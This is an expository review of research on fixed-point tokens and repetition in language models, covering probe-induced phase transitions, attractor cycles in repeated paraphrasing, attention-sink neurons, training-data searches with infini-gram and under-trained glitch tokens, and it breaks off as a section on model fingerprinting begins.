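To measure how a small change spreads, he ran two copies of the ring that differed in one token and used the same random numbers for both. If the model reads the same tokens in both copies, it writes the same new token in both. All later differences therefore come from the original change.

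The differences survived above a sharply defined temperature and died out below it. For Pythia 410M, that temperature was between 0.4343 and 0.4391. The way the differences died out near that point also matched directed percolation, a standard physics model of processes that either spread indefinitely or stop. This looked like a phase transition, a sudden change in collective behavior like the freezing of water.

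The cause was the newline. Sampling at a temperature of 0.02 is almost greedy, so with r = 2 each update is essentially a step of the two-token map. In Pythia 410M, that map sent 18 of 24 random starts to the newline. The newline filled 81 of the 96 positions in the ring, which erased nearly all differences between the copies.

Several changes to the experiment weakened or removed the effect. Putting a BOS token in front of the window greatly reduced the share of newlines. With a window of three or more tokens, Pythia no longer stood out from the other models. Masked language models, which predict a hidden token from the text on both sides of it, showed no transition. In ordinary generation, a changed token still made a difference in all 96 trials across three Pythia models, because a model that only adds text never overwrites the change.

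Vera Zúñiga's conclusion that the transition comes from the probe is well supported, but the further claim that it reveals nothing about any language model goes too far. With the same probe, GPT-2 Medium did not freeze. Its 24 starts ended on 11 different tokens, and its most common token filled only about 15% of the ring. The probe makes a transition possible, but one occurs only if the model has a fixed point that attracts most starts. In a later census, Zúñiga measures this property and treats it as a difference between models.

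Based on this experience, the paper proposes a test in which a researcher changes the model and the probe one at a time. If a reading changes with the probe but not with the model, it reflects the probe.

The rate at which differences grow in the ring shows why both steps matter. Across ten models it varied by only 0.051, while changes to the window and temperature moved it between 0.122 and 0.804, so it is nearly useless for comparing finished models. It can still track how one model develops. When he kept the probe fixed and followed Pythia 410M through training, the rate rose from −0.02 at step 256 to 0.19 at step 1,000.

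The fraction of the ring made up of its most common token worked better. It varied by 0.923 across models, and models ranked similarly across six versions of the probe, with an average correlation of 0.75.

φ gives a mixed result on the same test. It differs greatly between models when the probe is fixed, so it does contain information about them. It also changes greatly with the window and the prefix, and a prefix can reverse the order of the models. "Pythia 410M is a funnel" is therefore short for a claim about Pythia 410M when it reads two tokens with nothing in front of them.

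### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, studied a very different map. They asked a model to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Each step turns one whole text into another, which takes many forward passes and requires the model to follow an instruction.

The texts did not become more and more varied. They mostly alternated between two versions, so each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. Wang and colleagues measured this as

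τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

where Tᵢ is the text after round i and d is the edit distance, scaled from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones. On English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. The cycles are therefore approximate. At a τ of 0.81, texts two rounds apart still differ by an average edit distance of 0.19.

The comparison between neighboring rounds shows a cycle of two, since odd-numbered versions resembled each other more than they resembled even-numbered ones. A high τ alone wouldn't prove this, because a text that never changed would have a τ of 1.

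The task discourages fixed points because the model is told to rephrase each text, and a fixed point would be a text it returns unchanged. The shortest cycle that follows the instruction has two texts. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required the new text to differ from both, the cycle lengthened to three texts.

Their sampling method may also have strengthened the pattern, because they generated ten candidates in each round at a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the most probable one. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle. Higher temperatures made the versions differ more, but the alternation persisted until the output became nonsense.

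The cycles also persisted when Wang and colleagues switched randomly between four prompts or alternated between four models. They conclude that the attractors are not specific to one model and reflect forms of text that many models tend to produce. This seems to conflict with Vera Zúñiga's finding that the same prefix can push different models in opposite directions, but he points out that the two experiments have little in common. His map has no task or randomness, and he applies one prefix to separate models, whereas Wang and colleagues mix models within a single chain.

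He suggests that the shared attractors may come from the task, which instruct models have all learned to perform similarly. Running the paraphrasing loop on base models, or with different instructions, would test this. Wang and colleagues tried four other tasks and found τ between 0.65 and 0.87. But they chose tasks whose steps can be undone, such as polishing a text or translating it back and forth. The translation loop returns to the original language every second round by design. A loop of instructions that discard information, such as repeated summarizing, would better test whether the cycles depend on the task.

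## What repeated tokens do inside the network

The searches described so far show which token a model predicts, but not which parts of the network produce that prediction. No published study appears to have traced a fixed-point token to a circuit, meaning a small set of attention heads and neurons that together produce a behavior. The closest evidence comes from studies of very long runs of one token, loops in ordinary text, and untrained networks.

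### How the first token becomes an attention sink

In most transformers the first token is an attention sink, almost regardless of what it is. The usual explanation is that attention weights have to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. A model can depend heavily on this. In an experiment by Xiao and colleagues (2023), which Vera Zúñiga describes, removing the first four tokens raised Llama-2-13B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.40 to 5,158. Replacing them with four line breaks instead gave a perplexity of only 5.60.

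Yona and colleagues looked for the parts of LLaMA-2 7B that create the sink. In the first attention layer, a token's query and key are nearly at right angles, so the token gets a low score for itself and attends mostly to other tokens. The first token has no others to attend to, so all of its attention goes to itself and its output is its own value vector. This output differs so clearly from those of later tokens that a single neuron in the layer's feed-forward network can tell them apart.

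In the next layer, two neurons respond to this mark by adding very large values to the first token's hidden state, the vector that a position carries from one layer to the next. Later layers then give that position much of their attention. To find these "sink neurons", Yona and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they contributed to the BOS token's hidden state. They then set the strongest contributors to zero and selected those whose removal made the hidden state much smaller.

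### Why a long run gets the same mark

The first layer detects whether a token has anything different before it, not whether it is in position one. When the input is a single token repeated, every copy meets this condition. Liu proved that the second copy has exactly the same hidden state as the first, so if one is a sink, the other is too.

When the sequence starts with a BOS token, each copy can still attend to a token other than the repeated one, and the mark appears only once the copies outweigh the BOS token. The theorem by Yona and colleagues implies that this eventually happens. The table shows how many repetitions it took in four models, and the last column gives the effect of a patch the researchers designed to stop it.

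| Model | Repetitions needed | Sink neurons | Their layer | Benchmark changes with patch (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 1 | third | −1.83 to +0.26 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | 2 | second | −0.18 to +0.97 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 | second | not reported |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | 2 | second | −1.11 to −0.48 |

The nearly ninefold range may reflect small differences in attention scores. In the simplified calculation, if the BOS token outscores each copy by g, its share of attention falls to half after exp(g) copies. If the mark appears at about that point, 450 copies correspond to g = 6.1 and 4,000 copies to g = 8.3.

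Setting the sink neurons to zero in LLaMA-2 greatly reduced the magnitude of the hidden states for both the BOS token and tokens repeated 1,200 times. Results were similar in the other three models. This is good causal evidence that the same neurons enlarge the hidden states of the first token and the repeated ones. The explanation of the first attention layer is less general, because Yona and colleagues observed that behavior only in LLaMA-2.

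Some tokens, including "Another", "bit" and "dust", did not form a sink in LLaMA-2 no matter how they were repeated. According to the theorem, either the runs were too short for those tokens, or the tokens do not become sinks even when they stand alone. Feeding "dust" to the model with no BOS token would show which is true.

### Switching the circuit off

The patch lets only the first token become a sink. It copies a sink neuron's activation at the second token, which is usually an ordinary token, to every later position. In one LLaMA-1 example without the patch, a run of "poem" turned into a passage about the United States in the nineteenth century. In another example with the patch, the model kept repeating "company". Long repetition can also make some models output passages from their training data, but it is unknown how a sink would cause this.

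Yona and colleagues describe the patch's effect on five standard benchmarks as negligible. That is fair for the two LLaMA models, except that LLaMA-1 dropped 1.83 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Mistral's score fell on all five benchmarks, by an average of 0.7 points, so the patch may slightly reduce that model's performance.

The patch would not work on a run that consists only of one repeated token, which is the input that matters most for fixed points. The second position in such a run is itself a sink, so the patch would copy the sink's activation to the rest of the run.

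### What the one-token test reads

Liu's test gives the model a single token, which is therefore the first token. In a model with this circuit, the prediction then comes from a greatly enlarged hidden state, which normally occurs only at the start of ordinary text. A token that passes the test might therefore not follow itself in the middle of a text, and a token that often repeats there might fail.

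When a prompt is followed by a long run of one repeated token, the same enlarged state appears late in the run. By then the model's prediction approaches the one it makes in the bare test, so a token that fails the test should stop repeating. Nobody has checked whether the words that models fail to keep repeating are the ones that fail Liu's test.

The "company" example suggests that the enlarged state may reduce repetition. If so, disabling the sink neurons might increase the number of fixed-point tokens. But this is weak evidence, because it is only one example and the patched model could also have been copying the long pattern in its context.

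The enlargement could also blur the differences between tokens. Each layer normalizes its input, so when a few neurons add a huge vector in one direction, everything else in the hidden state becomes relatively small, including information about the token's identity. If this information disappeared completely, the model would make the same prediction after every token, and at most one token could be a fixed point. The base version of Qwen 3 8B has 802 fixed points, so the token's identity does reach the output in that model.

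Yona and colleagues did not test any of the model families in Liu's search, so we don't know whether those models have the same circuit. A researcher could find any sink neurons they have, set them to zero and repeat the test on the whole vocabulary. The result would be easy to interpret because a lone token's attention weight is always one. Removing the neurons could change the hidden state but not where the attention goes.

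### Sink strength and the fixed-point fraction

Vera Zúñiga asked whether attention sinks could explain why a BOS token raises φ in some models and lowers it in others. He measured how the token changed both φ and attention to the first position.

| Model | Change in sink strength | Change in φ |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-1B-Base | +0.040 | +0.693 |
| Minerva-3B-base | +0.068 | −0.323 |
| Pythia 410M, deduplicated | −0.020 | −0.422 |
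| Qwen1.5-1.8B | +0.030 | −0.510 |
| SmolLM-1.7B | +0.148 | −0.562 |

The two quantities moved in the same direction in only two of the five models. This counts against a strong link but doesn't rule out a moderate one. A predictor that is right 80% of the time would get two or fewer of five models right only about 6% of the time.

The two columns also seem to use different baselines. Vera Zúñiga describes a comparison between a BOS token and an ordinary prefix of the same length, but the changes in φ match the difference between a BOS token and no prefix. Replacing the first token and adding one are different interventions, so both measurements should use the same pair of inputs.

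He then tested whether his unusual inputs caused the mismatch, using random tokens and real text at five lengths from 2 to 512 tokens. In all six models, the first position's attention grew with length relative to an equal share. It was about twice an equal share at 2 tokens and about 144 times at 512, or 28% of all attention. A BOS token never clearly weakened the sink on real text of at least eight tokens, but on random tokens it weakened the sink in some models at every length. He concludes that the mismatch does not refute the sink account, because the two-token map operates outside the conditions that account describes.

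This conclusion is reasonable, but the sink account may not imply a shared direction. Without a prefix, the first token of the pair can become the sink. With a BOS token, the BOS token becomes the sink instead, and both tokens of the pair have more ordinary hidden states. This may change the prediction, but the rest of the network determines whether the new prediction is a repetition. Measuring the size of the pair's hidden states with and without the BOS token would test the sink account more directly.

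### Copying heads and repetition features

Loops in ordinary text need not come from the sink circuit. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) used three Pythia models to compared loops that arose from natural text with loops induced by a repeated sequence in the prompt. Repeated sequences led to loops every time. Natural text led to loops in 82.5% of cases for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 98.9% for the 70-million-parameter model.

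In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a few specialized attention heads were active in loops induced by a repeated sequence, and the model became confident only around the second cycle. In natural loops, many heads were active and the model was confident from early on. Under random sampling, when the prompt contained several cycles, induced loops usually kept the same text, while natural loops kept repeating but changed what they repeated. The difference between the two kinds of loop was less clear in the smallest model, which relied on the same two heads in both cases.

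Copying from earlier text cannot explain a fixed-point token. A typical copying head, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. When the input is a single token, there is no earlier occurrence to copy from. When the input is only that token repeated, Liu's proof rules out any effect from recognizing the repetition.

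A copying head might still create a fixed point in a simpler way. If its output raises the logit of whatever token it attends to, then in Liu's test it must raise the logit of the input token, which receives all of its attention. In ordinary text, the same head could attend mostly to the sink and have little effect. This is a conjecture, but it is easy to test by setting each head's output to zero in turn and checking which fixed-point tokens are no longer the top prediction.

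Natural loops may be more similar to fixed points. In these loops, attention goes disproportionately to tokens that carry little information, and Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the model falls back on repetition when it cannot retrieve relevant context. When the input is a single token, the model has almost no context to retrieve.

Other researchers look for the individual neurons or features that accompany a loop. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers collected endless loops from Qwen3-8B and compared each repeated token's first and last occurrence to find the features whose activation had risen most. Suppressing these features reduced repetition, and amplifying them made normal responses repetitive, so the features help cause loops.

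The same features were active when the model repeated a question on request or copied the options of a multiple-choice problem. This seems to conflict with Mahaut and Franzon's finding of separate mechanisms, but both results can hold if different heads start a loop but lead to a similar internal state. Mahaut and Franzon found that the two kinds of loop may become more alike in later cycles, and the *Qwen-Scope* method selects features from the last repetition.

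That method cannot find the cause of a loop in a bare run, because the first and last copies have identical hidden states and no feature becomes more active between them. But a quick check is possible on a model that Liu also tested. If the repetition features are already active on a single copy of a fixed-point token and inactive on other tokens, ordinary loops and fixed points probably share part of their mechanism.

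*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) takes a similar approach. It narrows the search to particular layers, then deactivates the repetition features it finds there. An earlier search, in *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024), used 1,000 looping texts from each of four models, all with at least 50 tokens before the loop began. This requirement excludes any text that repeats from its first token.

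### Preferences that exist before training

Some preferences for particular tokens come from the architecture and its random starting weights. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave untrained networks thousands of random token sequences and recorded the top prediction after each. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 and no preference among tokens, each token would rank first after about 0.002% of sequences. In a GPT-2-style network with 1.2 billion parameters, one token was the top prediction after 10.2% of 1,024-token sequences. Changing the random seed changed which token ranked first most often. The effect was far weaker in a small LLaMA-style network, where the most frequent top prediction appeared after less than 0.1% of sequences.

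The cause is the activation function in the feed-forward network. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its outputs are never negative and vectors from unrelated inputs point partly in the same direction. Take two independent, normally distributed inputs a and b with mean zero and variance σ²:

E[ReLU(a)·ReLU(b)] = σ²/(2π) and E[ReLU(a)²] = σ²/2

The ratio is 1/π, so the expected cosine similarity between two unrelated vectors rises from 0 to about 0.32 after one layer. An attention layer that averages T such vectors keeps the shared part and cancels much of the rest, which raises the similarity to

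T/(T + π − 1)

This is 0.98 for 128 tokens, and still 0.32 for one token or a run of identical tokens. In an untrained network, Liu's test would therefore avoid the amplification from attention that makes a favorite token dominate after longer inputs.

These preferences are unlikely to explain the fixed points in trained models. Li and colleagues trained a network on web text and found that its final hidden states were still weakly correlated with those of the untrained version. They measured coordinates of the hidden state, so the result doesn't show that a favorite token survives training. A single favorite also couldn't account for hundreds of fixed-point tokens, because a model that always predicted it would have only one. It could account for a funnel, but all four Pythia models in the census end most often on the newline. Four random initializations would almost never favor the same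 token, so the models' training text is a more likely reason.

The starting weights may matter more for attention sinks. In an untrained network, attention roughly averages the value vectors, so if these are uncorrelated and have variance σ², the output at position i has variance σ²/i. The first token keeps the full variance and therefore stands out before any training. Li and colleagues argue that this difference is a cause of attention sinks in trained models. When the input is only one token repeated, the value vectors are identical, so every copy keeps the full variance and looks like a first token.

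Running Liu's test on untrained networks would provide a baseline. This would be especially informative for Gemma 3, because shared input and output embeddings might produce many fixed-point tokens before training. Repeating the test at intervals during training would show which fixed points were there from the start and which ones training created.

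## What fixed-point tokens say about training data

Many of the fixed-point tokens in *Defying Transformers* are strings that people type over and over, such as "????", "666", "hhh" and "blah". Liu suspects they became fixed points because the training data contains long runs of them. If so, a list of fixed-point tokens could expose faults in a training set, or reveal some of the text used to train a model whose developer keeps the data secret.

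### Fixed points in a bigram model

A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone, using nothing but counts. If cnt(a) is the number of times token a occurs in the data, and cnt(ab) is the number of times b comes directly after a, then

P(b | a) = cnt(ab) / cnt(a)

A token is a fixed point of this model if its most common successor is itself. Each row of the table counts what comes after one of the four tokens in an invented text.

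| Current token | blah | comma | very | good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blah | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| comma | 40 | 0 | 1,400 | 160 | 1,600 |
| very | 0 | 200 | 300 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| good | 0 | 1,370 | 290 | 40 | 1,700 |

A token is a fixed point only if it follows itself more often than any other token follows it. "Blah" follows itself in 60 of 100 cases, so it is a fixed point. "Very" follows itself 300 times, but it isn't a fixed point because "good" follows it 1,500 times. A token with few ordinary uses can more easily be a fixed point.

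A run of n copies of a token adds n − 1 pairs in which the token follows itself, so a single document that repeats "very" 1,300 times in a row would make "very" a fixed point too.

### What a transformer adds

A transformer's training loss is lowest when its next-token probabilities after each input match the frequencies in the data. Developers commonly join their documents end to end and cut the text into pieces of equal length, so a piece can start with almost any token. When the input is a single token, the best prediction is therefore close to the bigram model's.

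Long runs count for more in a transformer, though. A RoPE model with an ordinary softmax has to make the same prediction after one copy of a token as after many, so training pools all these cases. A run of 200 copies contains 199 pairs, but a piece can start at any copy. Over all those starting points, the model has to predict another copy 19,900 times from a context containing only copies. An ordinary occurrence of the token contributes only one context of this kind. As long as a run fits inside a piece, its weight grows roughly with the square of its length.

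This describes an ideal model that fits every token's statistics separately. A real transformer uses the same weights for all tokens, so it can generalize. After learning that "hhh" and "666" tend to repeat, it might predict repetition for a similar string that never appears twice in a row in the training data.

The architecture can probably produce fixed points as well. In the base version of Gemma 3 1B, 83% of the vocabulary (217,240 tokens) passes Liu's test. Most words almost never follow themselves in ordinary text, so runs of the same token in the training data can't be the direct reason that most of these tokens pass.

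### Searching OLMo 2's training data

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo 2 models, so Liu could look for the runs using infini-gram, a search engine he had built with colleagues. It relies on a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the text (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024, *Infini-gram*).

The text "aabaca" has six suffixes, each running from one of its letters to the end. In alphabetical order, they are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. All the suffixes that begin with "a" are together in the first four places, so "a" occurs four times. To count any string, the program only needs the first and last suffixes that begin with it, which it can find by repeatedly halving the list. This takes about 42 steps for four trillion entries. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

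The index for OLMo 2 13B Instruct covers 4.61 trillion tokens in 3.16 billion documents, according to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page. *Defying Transformers* reports three searches:

- "Blah" is a fixed-point token of the 13B base model. The word occurs ten times in a row in 66,000 places.
- "Á" is the top fixed-point token of the 13B instruct model, and a fixed point in every OLMo 2 model that Liu tested. A string of ten occurs in 25,000 places, mostly in Flan, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions. OLMo 2 saw Flan in mid-training, a late stage of training on selected data.
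- "ffi" is another top fixed-point token in the family. It apparently comes from software that misread equations in scientific papers.

The last two are the most persuasive, because they would be hard to guess from everyday writing. They also show how the method could be useful, since each search led from an odd token to an odd part of the data.

"Á" ranks at the top even though it has far fewer runs than "blah". The bigram model suggests this may be because the letter is so rare in English that few other tokens follow it. It may also be because Flan came late in training. The searches don't distinguish between these explanations.

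### The missing control

Infini-gram counts overlapping matches separately, so ten copies of "blah" in a row give one match and a hundred give 91. The 66,000 matches could come from 66,000 people who each typed the word ten times, or from a single file with 66,009 copies in a row.

The index also splits text with Llama 2's tokenizer instead of OLMo 2's. Tokenizers often store repeated characters as one token, as with "????" and "hhh", so the same letter ten times in a row may not be ten tokens for OLMo 2.

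The biggest problem is that Liu started from tokens he knew to be fixed points and then looked for runs of them. In 4.61 trillion tokens, many different tokens must occur in long runs. We don't know how many tokens that aren't fixed points have equally long runs. If thousands do, we learn little from finding runs of "blah".

Vera Zúñiga's sweep over common strings suggests this could be a serious problem. Pythia 410M and Mamba 370M were both trained on The Pile, yet hundreds of the strings are fixed points in Mamba but not in Pythia.

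An instruct model starts from the base model's weights and keeps most of what it learned in pretraining, yet the number of fixed-point tokens fell from 802 to 20 between the base and instruct versions of Qwen 3 8B. The runs were still in the pretraining data, so the lack of a fixed point is also poor evidence that the data contains no such run.

An experiment by Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) in *Repetition In Repetition Out* suggests why later training could have such a large effect. They trained Llama 2 7B further on three sets of instructions and replies, then measured rep-2, the share of two-word sequences in a text that repeat an earlier one.

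| Further training | rep-2 of the added data | rep-2 of the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia text | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 10.3% | 54.1% |

The model's repetition fell sharply only when the new data contained little repetition. The mixed set reduced the model's repetition slightly, although it was almost as repetitive as the Wikipedia text, which increased it. Alpaca differs from Wikipedia in many other ways, such as the length of its texts, so the table doesn't isolate repetition in the data as the cause. But it shows that a small amount of late data can override a tendency from pretraining. If fixed points behave similarly, they reflect the last texts a model was trained on more than the bulk of its data.

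### Measuring precision and recall

A proper test would cover the whole vocabulary and measure both precision, the share of fixed-point tokens that have long runs in the data, and recall, the share of tokens with long runs that are fixed points. Liu's three examples don't provide either measure.

The base version of OLMo 2 13B has 95 fixed points in a vocabulary of 100,352. Suppose 80 of them have long runs, a precision of 84%. If only 2,000 tokens in the vocabulary have long runs, 95 random tokens would include about two of them, so 80 would be very strong evidence of a link, even though recall would be only 4%. If 80,000 tokens have long runs, 95 random tokens would include about 76 of them, so 80 would be almost no evidence of a link.

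The researcher should decide in advance what counts as a long run and how many separate documents it must appear in. Each fixed-point token also needs a comparison group of equally common tokens that are not fixed points. Running the same test on the base and instruct models would show how much the link weakens with later training.

None of this takes much computation once an index exists. Liu and colleagues report that infini-gram takes 40 milliseconds to return the full next-token distribution for a bigram. At that speed, finding the most common successor of every OLMo 2 token takes a little over an hour. Building an index with OLMo 2's own tokenizer is harder. The original design stores each token in two bytes, which allows at most 65,536 different tokens. That is too few for OLMo 2's vocabulary, so the index would need a wider format.

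Even perfect precision would show only a correlation. To test whether long runs of a token in the training text cause it to become a fixed point, a researcher could pick 1,000 tokens at random, insert long runs of each token from one half into a small model's training text, and compare how many tokens in each half become fixed points. Varying the length and number of the runs would also show whether one document containing such runs is enough to create a fixed point.

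Fixed points have limited practical value for someone who already has the training data, because a program can scan the data for runs directly. Fixed points would only add information about which runs affected the model. They would be more valuable for models whose training data is secret, but guesses about that data are much harder to check.

### Does the data or the network cause repetition?

Researchers disagreed about the causes of repetition in general well before Liu's search. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blame language itself. They start from a bigram model and define the inflow of a word b as the sum of its probabilities after every possible word a:

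inflow(b) = Σₐ P(b | a)

Generated text can easily return to a word with high inflow, and each time it may repeat what followed that word before. In the invented text above, the inflow is 1.30 for "very", 1.21 for the comma, 0.87 for "good" and 0.63 for "blah". "Good" occurs more often than the comma but has lower inflow, which is why Fu and colleagues treat inflow and frequency as different causes.

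Having high inflow is also different from being a fixed point. A token's inflow is the sum of its column in the table after each count is divided by its row total. Whether the token is a fixed point depends on how its diagonal entry compares with the rest of its row. "Blah" is the only fixed point and has the lowest inflow. Greedy decoding from any of the other three tokens cycles through "very", "good" and the comma forever.

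Fu and colleagues prove that an upper limit on their measure of repetition rises with inflow, but the measure itself may not rise with that limit. They extend the result to other models by treating each as a bigram model with small, independent random changes. The changes a transformer makes based on context are neither small nor random, so the extension may not apply to current models.

Li and colleagues have stronger evidence because they varied the training data. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by how repetitive they were, split each dataset into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training data.

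In another experiment, Li and colleagues hid repeated word sequences from the model's attention at random during training. On Wikipedia text, this cut the rep-2 of the output from 47.1% to 9.8%, while hiding the same number of random words cut it only to 38.3%. Human text had a rep-2 of 3.6%. But perplexity also worsened, from 22.0 to 28.3.

They also retested the inflow theory. Fu and colleagues had reduced repetition by merging high-inflow word pairs into single tokens. Merging only the pairs that were also repetitive worked nearly as well, with a rep-2 of 43.6% versus 41.9% for merging them all. Merging the same number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs made repetition worse, at 52.4%, so inflow seems to matter mainly because it overlaps with repetition.

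Other researchers look for the cause inside the trained network, in copying heads and repetition features. Their explanation is more compatible with the one based on training data than the dispute suggests. Li and colleagues' second experiment kept every word in the training text but stopped the model from attending to earlier copies. It therefore changed what the network could learn about copying, the mechanism these other researchers point to. The tenfold increase in repetition from the data to the output also needs an explanation in terms of the network.

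Vera Zúñiga cites two studies that connect the accounts directly. Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that repeated training data disproportionately damages induction heads. Aoyama and Wilcox (2026) found that how often word pairs repeat in the data determines whether these heads form.

### Evidence from the census

Vera Zúñiga compared models trained on the same data, The Pile, and showed that the training text alone doesn't determine whether random starts end on a repeating token. He adds that comparing finished models can't refute an experiment that changed the data.

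He also tried the reverse comparison, with the same architecture and different data. EleutherAI trained one set of Pythia models on The Pile and another on a version without near-duplicate documents. The fixed-point fraction φ of Pythia 410M was 0.458 with the original data and 0.427 with the deduplicated data. The difference is 3 starts out of 96, well within sampling error. Both models are funnels and end most often on the newline.

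The comparison is weaker evidence against the data account than it looks. The deduplicated Pile has about 207 billion tokens, but both models trained on about 300 billion, so the second model went through its data about 1.45 times. This restored some of the repetition that deduplication had removed. Vera Zúñiga points this out himself, and adds that Hernandez and colleagues found the damage from repeated data to be concentrated in a certain range of repetition, so the data account might not predict any change here.

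A more basic objection is that deduplication removes documents that resemble other documents but leaves repetition within a document. A web page with a hundred "blah"s survives if no other page resembles it, and blank lines survive everywhere. Even a perfectly controlled version of this comparison would therefore be weak evidence about whether runs of repeated tokens create fixed points.

In the inflow test, Vera Zúñiga asked whether the tokens on which trajectories end have unusually high inflow in ordinary text. He could measure this for 13 of his 17 models, and in 12 of them the endpoint was at or above the 90th percentile. But common tokens tend to have high inflow, so he compared each endpoint with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency. The endpoint had higher inflow than those tokens in only 1 of the 13 models, and the median endpoint was at the 32nd percentile, below the 50th expected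 by chance.

He repeated the comparison in other languages for three models whose endpoints are not English. The percentiles were 6 for Spanish, 16 for Korean and 96 for Japanese. Because he tested only one model per language, the Japanese result could be an exception or a coincidence.

The result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that inflow is not the real cause. It is weaker evidence about the data account as a whole, because inflow is the wrong statistic for explaining either why trajectories reach a token or why they stay there. The two-token map always takes the top prediction, so whether trajectories reach a token depends on how many token pairs have it as their top prediction, not on its total probability. Whether they stay depends on how often the token follows itself. Counting how often each endpoint occurs three times in a row in The Pile would test this second point directly,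 but nobody seems to have done it.

Most plausibly, the training data supplies the candidates for repetition, and the network determines which become fixed points. This would explain why Liu could trace his examples to runs in the data, and why two models trained on the same text can have such different lists of fixed points.

### Tokens that models fail to repeat

The opposite test, which looks for tokens that a model fails to repeat, has a much better record as a guide to training data. In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found tokens that GPT-3 models could not repeat on request, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, they gave three older models examples of strings being repeated, followed by one of 85 such tokens. GPT-2 small repeated 18 of the 85 tokens, compared with 82 of 100 ordinary English words. GPT-2 XL repeated 43 of the tokens and 98 of the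 words, and GPT-J repeated 17 and 100. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the models had rarely or never seen the odd tokens in training.

This can happen because developers build the tokenizer before training the model, often from different text. A string that is common in the tokenizer's data gets its own token, but that token may rarely appear in the model's training data. Such tokens are called glitch tokens or under-trained tokens.

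Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned the idea into a systematic method. They first look at the model's weights. If a token never appears in the input during training, nothing in the text updates its input embedding, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights, pulls it toward zero. Training also keeps lowering the scores of tokens that are never the right answer, so their output vectors come to point in a similar direction. They rank tokens by these signs, then prompt the model to repeat the most suspicious 2%. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt.

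For OLMo v1.7, an earlier open model, they had the control that Liu's searches lack. They compared the signs in the weights with the number of times each token occurred in training, and the two correlated strongly across ten orders of magnitude. Prompting the model with all 49,575 testable tokens confirmed 191, while testing only the top 2% had confirmed 175, or 92% as many.

Models that share a tokenizer provide further evidence. The developers of GPT-NeoX built its tokenizer from The Pile. Pythia 6.7B uses that tokenizer and also trained on The Pile, and it had 14 confirmed tokens. OLMo v1.7 uses nearly the same vocabulary but trained on other data, and it had 178. This large difference is in the direction that the theory predicts, although the models also differ in ways other than their training data.

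Tokenizer design also affects how many tokens are under-trained. *MUTANT* (2025) trained small models with two tokenizers built from the same corpus, which differed only in the last tenth of the vocabulary. The tokenizer that filled this part with multi-word tokens produced far fewer under-trained tokens. The researchers found these by adding dummy tokens that never occurred in the data and looking for tokens with similar embeddings. A search for fixed points could do the same with dummy tokens that occur only in long runs.

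Newer detectors are designed to avoid testing every token. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes GlitchHunter, which looks for clusters of embeddings, and GlitchMiner, which uses gradients to search for tokens that make the model's prediction uncertain.

Current models still fail to repeat many tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies. Qwen3.8-27B failed on 16,884 of 248,320 tokens, Gemma 4 31B on 21,740 of 262,144 and Llama 3.1 8B on 11,733 of 128,256. Failure rates across the ten models ranged from 6.8% to 9.6%.

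These rates are many times higher than the 0.1% to 1% typical of Land and Bartolo's results, but the tests differ too much to show that the problem has grown. Tang and colleagues count any output that is not an exact match as a failure, whereas Land and Bartolo confirm a token only if the model almost never produces it. So most of the newer failures probably involve tokens that appeared in the training data but that the model handles badly.

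A failure to repeat a token is also better evidence about the token than about its text. Tang and colleagues fixed about 82% of the repetition failures by feeding the models the same strings as sequences of other tokens. A string can be common in the training data while its own token is under-trained, if the tokenizer usually splits the string differently in context.

The lists of fixed-point tokens and under-trained tokens could be used to check each other. A token is a fixed point only if the model gives it the highest score as the next token after itself, and training pushes down the scores of tokens the model never sees, so the lists should hardly overlap. Gemma 3 1B would be the most informative case. Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 under-trained tokens in the first Gemma 2B, and Gemma 3 probably has many as well. If a large share of them were among Gemma 3 1B's 217,240 fixed points,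 repetition in the training data could not explain why those tokens are fixed points, because the model would hardly have seen them.

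## Whether fixed points can identify a model

Liu noticed that models from the same family share many fixed-point tokens, which suggests that these tokens could also help identify a model. Someone who pays for a model through an online service sees only its output and can't check which model is running. A company could also fine-tune another company's model and claim to have trained it from scratch. If every family had its own set of fixed-point tokens, the set could work as a fingerprint.

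In September 2026, Vera Zúñiga tested whether a model's set of fixed-point tokens can identify it. The set identified models poorly, but the model's predictions for tokens that aren't fixed points worked better.

### Distances between sets

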